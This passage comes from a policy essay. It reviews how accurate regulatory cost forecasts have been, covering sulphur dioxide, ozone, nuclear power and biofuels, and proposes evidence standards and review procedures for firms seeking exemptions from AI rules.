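We can't tell from seven cases how often forecasts of ruin come true, but economists have checked cost forecasts for larger groups of rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, looked for rules where a government agency had published a forecast and someone, usually an academic, had later estimated the actual cost. They found only 28, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it, and by that standard forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

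Some of those apparent savings came from rules that achieved less than planned. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If 60 plants ignore the rule and the other 40 pay $300,000 each, the total is only $12 million, although each complying plant paid 50% more than the agency expected. Similarly, companies spent far less than OSHA had forecast on its 1970s rule on coke oven fumes, largely because many of them didn't comply.

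Cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, is therefore a better test of a forecast. An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), gives the breakdown for 25 rules. The EPA's forecasts of unit cost were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. OSHA's were too high for three, too low for two and accurate for three.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews major rules before agencies issue them. OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* compares forecasts with results for 47 federal rules. Agencies overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, but only because of a single study of energy standards for household appliances. Without that study, 12 cost forecasts were too high and 12 were too low. Agencies did worse on benefits, which they overestimated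 for 19 rules and underestimated for two.

EPA (2014) later checked the costs of five of its own rules and struggled to find out what companies had spent. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, collected 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, including those five. They could judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were too high and one was about right.

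| Study | What it compared | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 version | Total cost, 25 rules | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 version | Cost per unit, 25 rules | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| OMB | Cost, 47 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Fraas and colleagues | Cost per unit, 13 rules | 4 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports 34 comparisons across 24 rules and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The samples overlap, and researchers tend to study rules that leave good records. Rules that let companies trade permits are heavily represented because permit prices are public, and cost forecasts for those rules were nearly always too high. Agencies probably overestimate costs somewhat more often than they underestimate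 them, but errors in both directions seem common.

All these forecasts came from agencies, but most warnings about AI rules come from companies. The evidence on company forecasts is older and more limited. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, who compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with the spending that industries reported. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and the industries' own overestimates were somewhat larger.

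### Why forecasts miss

Companies often find a cheaper method than the one in the forecast, as the plastics manufacturers did with vinyl chloride. When the US government limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, its analysts didn't expect car makers to switch to a refrigerant called HFC-134a, which nobody could produce commercially in 1986. Within a few years, most new American cars were using it. Sometimes the method is very simple. Officials setting a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers changed their practices and only three cows had to be destroyed.

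Delay accounts for some of these savings. If an industry's protests postpone a rule for two years, engineers have two more years to find a cheaper way to comply, and the protests seem exaggerated once the actual cost is known. The original forecast might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

Agencies also misjudge what would have happened without the rule, which economists call the baseline. Fraas and colleagues found this error in eight of their 13 cases. One of the worst errors concerned a 2010 rule requiring fuel companies to blend ethanol and other biofuels into petrol and diesel. EPA expected petrol to cost nearly twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, and therefore expected the rule to save money. But the two prices stayed close together, and a cheap new form of ethanol that EPA was counting on was never produced in large amounts. Morgenstern reports that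 in 2013 the price of the credits companies used to show compliance, which is an upper limit on the rule's effect on fuel prices, exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. Speculation probably explains some of that gap, but the case shows that new technology does not always make compliance cheaper.

Finally, the people who supply the figures often gain from high ones. Agencies get most of their cost data from the industries they regulate. A company will complain about an estimate that is far too low, but it has no reason to mention one that is far too high. Even an honest estimate can be too high, because an engineer asked what a proposed rule would cost may quote the price of equipment already on sale rather than spend months designing something better for a rule that may never pass. Agencies have their own reasons to estimate high, since some laws require them to show that existing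 technology can meet the standard, and a low estimate is easier to attack in court.

### Sulphur dioxide

In 1990 Congress limited the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit, because it causes acid rain. Plants received tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton. In 1997 an allowance sold for about $75, and campaigners have cited the comparison ever since.

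Part of the saving came from scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust. Forecasters had assumed that a scrubber would capture at most 85% of the sulphur and work about 85% of the time, so it would remove 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% overall. In practice both figures were about 95%, so scrubbers removed 90%. Each scrubber therefore removed a quarter more sulphur than forecast, which cuts the cost per ton by about 20% if the scrubber costs no more to run.

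Forecasters also thought older boilers could burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulphur coal, but engineers found that some could take 40%. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states. Even without the rule, this and other changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons.

But the price of an allowance is the cost of removing one more ton, not the average cost of the tons already removed. Many companies had built expensive scrubbers early and cut emissions by more than the law required. Their spare allowances pushed the price down, but the companies still had to pay for the scrubbers. Fraas and colleagues report that the programme cost about $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, within EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion. The 1997 allowance price therefore makes the forecasts look much worse than they were,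 at least for the early years. The price briefly passed $1,500 in late 2005, when companies expected a much stricter limit.

### What environmental rules do to competitiveness

A forecast can be right about a rule's cost but wrong about whether that cost drives business abroad. In 1995 Adam Jaffe and three colleagues reviewed the evidence on American manufacturing and found little sign that environmental rules had greatly harmed its competitiveness. Compliance averaged about 2% of production costs, but more in chemicals, oil refining and metals. Differences in wages, skills and access to raw materials mattered more than compliance costs to most companies choosing where to build.

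That same year Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed rules can make companies more competitive. They gave the example of Dutch flower growers, who faced strict limits on pesticides and fertiliser and began growing flowers in water and rock wool instead of soil. The new method also reduced disease and improved quality. Economists call this idea the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is that rules lead companies to innovate, and the strong version is that the innovation more than offsets the cost of the rule.

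Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that companies don't usually need a regulator to show them profitable opportunities. They cited government figures in which savings offset less than 2% of American spending on pollution control. Those figures probably missed some gains, such as better products, but they would have to be far too low to support the strong version.

Later evidence supports the weak version. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's 2017 review found that environmental rules lead to innovation in clean technology, but not enough to cover companies' costs. Countries that moved first suffered small losses in trade, jobs, productivity and new plants, mostly in the short run and in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily, such as cement, steel and basic chemicals. In an earlier study by the same researchers, a 10% increase in the gap between two countries'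 industrial energy prices raised imports by only 0.2%.

Averages can hide serious local harm. Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that polluting industries in American counties with strict air rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years, relative to counties with looser rules. The national loss was smaller because, as in the study of investment under the GDPR, the comparison counts a move twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other. Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson later found that the strict rules made polluting plants about 5% less productive.

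Abiri relies on this research to argue that AI rules often help innovation, and adds that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla did earn a great deal by selling emissions credits to other car makers. But the research as a whole supports the claim that rules do limited harm better than the claim that they pay for themselves.

### Costs that nobody records

Even an accurate figure for compliance spending can leave out much of what a rule costs. Harrington and colleagues list costs that agencies don't usually count, including managers' attention, interrupted production, discouraged investment and innovation that never happens. In two economic models, the long-run cost of regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending. Direct attempts to measure the hidden costs have produced very different results. One study of the steel industry found that each dollar of reported spending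 on pollution control was associated with up to $12 of total cost, while a study of 11 industries found only 80 cents, which suggests savings elsewhere in production.

Products that never reach the market are even harder to count. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines worked, and Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, though by less, so the law probably caused only part of the American decline.

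Nuclear power is the most serious example for people who fear that rules can slowly ruin an industry. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about three decades. Regulators often changed requirements during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans while they waited. Some reactors finished after the accident cost several times as much as earlier ones.

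Regulation was one of several causes. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and coal was cheap. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that supervision and other costs outside the reactor hardware explained more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea built standard designs repeatedly, and its costs fell. So a country can regulate reactors and still build them cheaply, but American regulators made standard designs harder to use by changing their demands.

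Studies of single rules would have missed this decline. OMB lists a 1984 nuclear safety rule that cost less than half of what regulators had forecast. But a rule can be cheaper than expected and still be one of many changes that together make a plant too slow to build.

### From money to months

This research can give a starting estimate for the cost of an AI rule. Scott Alexander guessed that safety laws of the current kind would add about 2% to training costs, which would set a developer back three to six days. Among the cost underestimates that OMB could measure, the largest was a factor of two. Doubling Alexander's figure to 4% makes the delay six to 12 days. If his guess were as far off as EPA's biofuel forecast at its worst, when credits cost 15 times the estimate, the cost would be 30%. The delay would then be about 13 times his original estimate, or six to 12 weeks, because each extra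 percentage point of cost adds slightly less delay than the one before. That would be a serious loss for a country with a lead of four to nine months, but it wouldn't end the lead.

The record is less useful for rules that make developers wait. Forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high because companies find better methods. They can find faster ways to test a model, but they can't shorten a 60-day waiting period set by law. They can still do other work during that time. The competitiveness studies also followed mature industries over many years. An effect that is small for the steel trade could matter more to AI developers who are only months ahead of their rivals.

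Suppose companies say that a testing rule will delay each new model by 12 weeks, eight for the tests and four for a compulsory wait. Companies tend to overestimate and will probably get faster at testing, so a sensible first step is to halve the eight weeks. Halving is a judgement, because no study has measured the size of either effect. The wait stays at four weeks, which gives a starting estimate of eight weeks for the total delay. The estimate should be lower if companies already run most of the tests voluntarily or can run them alongside other work. It should be higher if the regulator has too few staff to read the results, or is likely to change the requirements partway through, as happened with nuclear plants.

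## What evidence should be required before an exemption is granted?

The claimant usually holds the information that would improve an estimate like those eight weeks, but governments don't always ask for it. In March 2025 the Trump administration invited factories and power stations to request exemptions from new limits on toxic air pollution by email. The Clean Air Act allows such exemptions if the president finds that "the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that an exemption is in the interest of national security, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Exempts Coal-Fired Power Plants from Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*. Exemptions last up to two years, and the president can extend them for two more, as EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* explains.

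ProPublica obtained at least 3,000 pages of the emails. A manager at a Pennsylvania power plant that uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin wrote that keeping the plant's environmental costs low was important "for the security of the United States". The president approved the request 11 days later. ProPublica reported that about 200 plants had exemptions by mid-July 2026, including one that doesn't appear to exist. A complaint in a lawsuit over eleven coke plants, published by Earthjustice (2025), quotes the one sentence in which the president found that no commercially viable technology existed.

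Several utilities had said publicly that they were already installing controls to comply with the rules, although the White House says the rules demanded technology that does not exist. EPA's air-quality experts could have checked that claim, but they had no part in the decisions. The statute's conditions are sensible, since they cover both alternatives and time limits, but the process lacked evidence and anyone to examine it.

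### Six steps

A company asking for release from an existing rule should have to:

1. name the goal and say how anyone would measure it;
2. show how much the exemption raises the chance of reaching it;
3. show that it has tried or priced the alternatives;
4. show that rivals' responses wouldn't cancel the gain.

The government should then:

5. weigh the harm and identify who bears it;
6. limit what the exemption covers and how long it lasts.

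Requiring a measurable goal goes further than the proportionality test, in which courts ask of the goal only whether it is legitimate. But "leading in AI" is too vague a goal, because it describes what both Huang and Chhabra want, and they recommended opposite policies. A measurable goal would be a six-month lead over the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2028. With a number and a date, officials can check later whether the exemption helped.

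Judges usually ask whether a measure helps, but rarely by how much. Almost any measure helps a little. Philadelphia's transit police, for example, defended their running test with evidence that would have justified any cut-off. Applicants for an exemption should therefore also have to estimate how much difference it would make, and give a range, even though courts don't usually require this. Without that estimate, nobody can compare the exemption's benefit with its harm.

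The requirement to show that no suitable alternative exists has the most legal precedent. World trade panels, merger regulators, the Endangered Species Committee and EPA all impose it. Under the federal law on toxic chemicals, EPA can exempt a "critical or essential use" for which no "technically and economically feasible safer alternative" exists (quoted in Keller and Heckman, 2023). A company can also qualify if compliance would significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure (J. J. Keller Compliance Network). Guenther traced the clause's history and found that Congress never settled on a firm definition of "critical" or "essential".

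Some indispensability claims justify an exemption. When EPA banned TCE, a solvent that causes cancer, it granted time-limited exemptions for essential uses, according to the rule text attached to a petition by the Ohio Chemistry Technology Council (2025). Makers of separators for lead-acid batteries received one because they had no feasible substitute and virtually every car has such a battery. They then asked EPA to reconsider the exemption's limit on workers' exposure (Alliance for a Strong U.S. Battery Sector and Microporous, 2025). Their need for the solvent was real, but it did not determine how much of it workers could safely breathe.

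The evidence required of AI companies would also follow the failing-firm test, under which a company has to look for another buyer. A developer would list the publishers it approached, what it offered them and how they replied.

No exemption law seems to require evidence about how rivals would respond, although merger regulators do something similar when they ask whether new competitors would undo a price rise. Such evidence is worth requiring because a rival's response can reduce an exemption's benefit. Suppose an exemption would raise a country's chance of leading by 4 percentage points if its rival did nothing, but the rival drops the same rule and wins back 3. The first country gains only 1 point, and people in both countries bear the harm. The claimant can't know how Beijing will respond, but it can state the response it has assumed.

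The last step of the proportionality test is to weigh the harm, including who bears it, because a policy that benefits the whole country can still harm a few people unfairly. EPA took nearly two and a half years to finalize a draft rule on copper smelters, and heard from residents, Native American governments and companies in that time. According to ProPublica, the mining company Freeport-McMoRan emailed to say that compliance would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reduce emissions very little, and the president exempted its Arizona smelter in October 2025. Freeport may be right about the cost, but the president could exempt the smelter without anyone hearing again from the roughly 10,000 people who live in the three towns below it.

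Limits on exemptions are also common in law. A federal statute on the fuels that power plants may burn generally caps temporary exemptions at five years, counting renewals (CustomsMobile). The terms must also ensure that the plant complies once the exemption expires (OpenJurist, *42 USC 8324*), so the owner has to plan for that from the start.

### How much difference is enough?

Let *V* be the value of reaching the goal, *H* the net harm the exemption does, and *D* the amount by which it raises the chance of success. The exemption brings an expected gain of *D* × *V* and costs *H*, so it pays only if

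*D* × *V* > *H*, or *D* > *H*/*V*

In the invented example from the first section, leading in AI was worth 1,000 units and free copying did a net harm of 50, so the break-even point is 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points. The developer's claim of 60 points is well above that, but the corrected figure of 4 is below it.

A government that finds an exemption just short of break-even doesn't have to refuse it. It can change the terms:

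| Version of the exemption | *D* | *H* | Break-even | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying for five years | 4 points | 50 | 5 points | −10 |
| Free copying for two years | 3 points | 20 | 2 points | +10 |
| Only works whose owners nobody can find | 2.5 points | 10 | 1 point | +15 |
| All works, at a set fee | 3.5 points | 25 | 2.5 points | +10 |

The two-year sunset clause works here because the harm builds up evenly, at 10 a year, while most of the gain comes early, before developers have had time to sign licences. If the gain also came evenly, two years would bring only 1.6 points, worth 16 against a harm of 20. Shortening an exemption that isn't worth granting only reduces the net harm, unless the time removed would have done more harm than good. Similarly, narrowing the scope helps when the excluded cases do much of the harm and bring little of the gain, as when a publisher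 is easy to find and willing to sell.

Compensation is more complicated, because a payment moves a loss from one person to another without removing it. Suppose authors lose 80 under free copying. Of that, 30 is fees that developers keep, so the net harm is 50, from books no longer worth writing. A set fee might bring back half of those books, which would reduce the net harm to 25. It would also return the 30 to authors, a transfer that the net figure doesn't include.

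People will argue most about the value of leading, but they can use the formula without agreeing on it. With *D* at 4 points and *H* at 50, free copying is worthwhile for anyone who values leading at more than 50/0.04 = 1,250. Two legislators who put the value at 500 and 5,000 can both accept the 4-point estimate and vote differently. Evidence can narrow the range for *D*, but it can't settle their disagreement about the value.

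Sometimes the evidence doesn't have to narrow the range of estimates much. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each. If credible estimates for the set-fee version ran from 3 to 6 points, that version would be worthwhile under all of them, and a government could act without knowing which was right.

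### Which evidence counts most

A sensible way to rank evidence is by how hard it would be to produce if the claim were false. Anyone can assert that a rule would be ruinous, but it's much harder to run a fair experiment that shows a large loss when there isn't one.

| Evidence, strongest first | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison | It changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, as the Common Pile team did with training data | Small models may not behave like the largest ones |
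| Internal documents | Staff wrote them to make a decision, not to persuade a legislature | Lawyers tell staff what not to write down |
| Prices offered and refused | Somebody was ready to trade at that price | Meta had little reason to bargain once it had pirated books |
| The claimant's own conduct | It costs money to act on a belief, as Anthropic did when it delayed a model | The company may have had other reasons |
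| Experience abroad | A real country has lived with the rule | Japan also differs from America in chips and capital |
| Expert opinion | An expert can judge what nobody has measured | The claimant often picks the expert |
| Bare assertion | It tells officials what to investigate | It costs nothing to make |

The order is only a default. A large study of what happened abroad can deserve more weight than a small experiment, and a document written after a lawsuit began deserves less than one written before. Whoever runs the test should also say in advance what evidence would be enough, as the *Validity* paper recommends. Otherwise officials can accept weaker evidence from a claimant they like.

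Companies commenting on AI policy seldom supply much evidence that others can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses. Businesses relied on websites and cited research articles about a sixth as often. About half of their comments cited their own work, which wasn't unusual.

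Counting citations is a rough measure, though. A company that described its own test results without linking to anything would score zero, and Tran and colleagues left out appended reports. Companies have unpublished information that universities lack. The finding is a good reason for officials to ask companies for their internal figures, but a weaker reason to think the companies have no evidence.

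### Secret and commercial evidence

A developer won't publish its training results, and an army can't publish how it chooses targets. Secrecy is already a problem for people who challenge AI companies in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a circle in which challengers need evidence to persuade a judge to order disclosure, and need the disclosure to get the evidence. An exemption hearing can avoid this circle because the claimant is the one asking for something, so the government can refuse the exemption if the claimant won't show its evidence.

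Governments can examine confidential material without releasing it. In disputes over unfairly cheap imports, the US International Trade Commission gives lawyers for each side the other's confidential business data, which they may not share with their clients. Companies planning a large merger have to give regulators the analyses they prepared for their own directors. Both practices would suit AI. Lawyers and experts for authors could see what a developer's internal tests showed about books, and officials could read what the developer told its board a safety rule would cost.

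Independent auditors can check figures that officials don't understand, such as how much worse a model performs when its developer leaves a set of books out of the training data. The claimant should pay for the audit, but the government should choose the auditor, because auditors who hope for repeat business have a reason to please whoever hires them.

For military evidence, the best precedent is the privacy board whose members had security clearances and read the files on the phone-records programme. The same approach would help with xAI's data centre in Southaven. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Katherine Lin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" and that the company's chatbot has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran. A reviewer with a clearance could quickly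 find out how much of the site's computing the armed forces use.

Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime that can bring five years in prison, but the law covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, such as a committee's investigation. Prosecutors can also do little about forecasts. A claimant should therefore have to certify facts, such as which prices it was quoted, what its own staff estimated, and whether it holds any document that contradicts its case. In 1944, the War Department couldn't honestly have certified that it held no such document. A company that certifies something false should lose the exemption and repay what it saved.

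### When there is no time for proof

There are serious objections to requiring this evidence before granting an exemption. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a month's delay at the wrong time may be impossible to make up. The evidence that would settle a claim often arrives after the decision, as the dye shortage did in 1914. And a six-month inquiry in effect denies the claimant an exemption for those six months.

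Temporary exemptions would solve most of this problem. NASA and its contractors may use the banned solvent TCE in a sudden emergency if no feasible safer alternative is available at the time. If the use continues for more than 15 days, they must document a justification, according to the eCFR. A similar AI rule could exempt a company for 15 days based on a signed statement and for six months based on price quotes and delivery dates, with the full test required for anything longer. The company would get an immediate decision but would need stronger evidence to keep the exemption.

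Temporary exemptions tend to outlast their original terms. Mississippi gave some of xAI's temporary turbines five months beyond their 12-month limit because the permanent ones were late. The administration gave 71 coal plants two years' relief from the mercury rules, and in February 2026 it rolled back the rules themselves. An exemption should therefore end automatically, with a cap on its total length including renewals, and the holder should need new evidence to renew it. A late replacement shouldn't be enough to justify renewal, since the holder controls much of the delay.

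An end date also can't undo harm already done. A model keeps what it learned from a novel, and nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it. When the harm would be permanent, the government should ask for money or protective equipment at the start.

Losing a race may be irreversible, but so may an accident caused by an untested model. Suppose a safety rule lowers the chance of a disaster by *r*, and the disaster would cost *C*. Dropping the rule then does an expected harm of *r* × *C*, and pays only if

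*D* × *V* > *r* × *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that each month of lost lead lowers the chance of staying ahead by 3 percentage points, and that the disaster would be twice as bad as losing the lead. An estimate based on Scott Alexander's figures is that disclosure laws such as SB 53 shorten the lead by three to six days, which lowers the chance of staying ahead by 0.3 to 0.6 points. These laws are worth keeping if they cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.15 to 0.3 points. The 60-day wait before using each new model might shorten the lead by 126 days, or about 12 points if Chinese developers copied nothing, so it would have to cut the chance of disaster by more than 6 points. Nobody knows well how much either policy would cut that chance. But anyone who argues that one of these two outcomes would be irreversible has to consider whether the other would be too.

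### Should rules and exemptions meet the same standard?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that "highly committal" rules should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure. An industry facing rules also gains by calling for more research, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil-fuel interests later.

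Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They argue that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second, because process rules produce evidence. They propose 15 process measures.

They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose, including a vice president at Meta. The omission was a fault, and later work by the group lists such ties. It doesn't refute the argument, and the two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests. Bommasani and many of the same colleagues now want developers to test models before release and disclose more about safety, and want legal protection for outside researchers. They also recommend agreeing in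 advance which evidence would trigger which policy, so that people who expect different evidence can accept the same plan. Exemptions could likewise include the conditions that would end them.

Casper and colleagues are right about reporting rules for the largest developers, but they underestimate the cost to small firms when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". A quality-management system can cost a small European firm hundreds of thousands of euros. A threshold that exempts small companies would avoid most of this problem.

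Rules and exemptions both require comparing an expected gain with an expected harm, but who has to supply the evidence should differ. Courts usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception, partly because that party has the information, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning behind several proposals to put the burden on AI providers. A company asking for an exemption should also carry the burden because officials have already made the case for the rule.

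Requiring strong evidence for exemptions could let governments impose rules on weak evidence and then demand strong evidence to lift them. To prevent this, the government should bear the burden of justifying a new rule, and a company opposing it should only have to support its own factual claims, such as how long a test takes. If the rule is adopted without a proper case, the company should be able to challenge the rule as it applies to everyone.

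Requests for exemptions from reporting rules deserve the most suspicion. If a government excuses developers from reporting incidents because few are on record, it loses the information it needs to check whether that decision was right.

### Three claims put to the test

| Claim | Shown | Missing | Obtainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: without free use of copyrighted work, America loses the race | Owners of web pages are hard to find and pay | How much worse a leading model would be without unlicensed work | Matched models trained with and without that work, at increasing sizes; written quotes from publishers |
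| Safety: if Congress rushes to regulate, America loses the race | In one family of forecasts, a wait before using every new model costs months | Which rule, how long a delay, and how far China depends on American models | Developers' records of how long their tests take; results of Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Energy: xAI's turbines had to run without permits | The local grid couldn't supply the power in time; the military uses Grok | Why cleaner turbines or the older site in Memphis wouldn't do | Suppliers' quotes and delivery dates; the military's share of the computing, for a cleared reviewer |

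The evidence for the data claim goes only as far as the second step. Developers could supply the missing comparison within months, because they already run such experiments to choose their training data.

Johnson's safety claim was an argument against making a rule, so he didn't have to present a full case to Congress. But "regulate" could mean a disclosure law that adds days of delay or a waiting period that adds months, and the claim can't be tested until someone specifies which kind of rule is meant.

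The energy claim fails because xAI had alternatives. It could have applied for its permit earlier and fitted pollution controls, even if the data centre is "critical to the economy", as the Justice Department argued according to WGAU's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

### Who could run it

No existing body does all of this work, but several do parts of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has staff with security clearances and doesn't answer to the president. The International Trade Commission studies the competitiveness of American industries when Congress or the president asks. CAISI could check claims about how a rule affects a model, and the National Academies could assemble a mixed committee like the one that studied encryption. In Britain, Parliament has already required ministers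 to publish an economic assessment of the copyright options.

American copyright law offers a working model. It forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. The office takes comments in three rounds, requires each submission to address one proposed exemption, and publishes the whole record, according to NTIA (2015), the federal telecommunications agency that advises it. NTIA (2021) credits past exemptions with helping teachers, artists and people with disabilities. The agency also worried that people without a lawyer would struggle to take part. Authors or neighbours facing an AI company would have the same trouble unless somebody paid for their experts.

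According to the text at LegalFix, an applicant seeking to exempt government equipment from federal radiation standards explains how the standard would obstruct the equipment's use, what advantage the exemption would bring, how the applicant will otherwise protect people from radiation, and how long the exemption should last. An AI company could answer similar questions in a few pages, with its evidence attached.

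Whichever body reviews exemption requests, Congress should leave out any clause like the one that let Hegseth's finding replace the Endangered Species Committee's usual standards. The reviewers should treat a defence secretary's opinion as expert evidence and be free to ask what it is based on.
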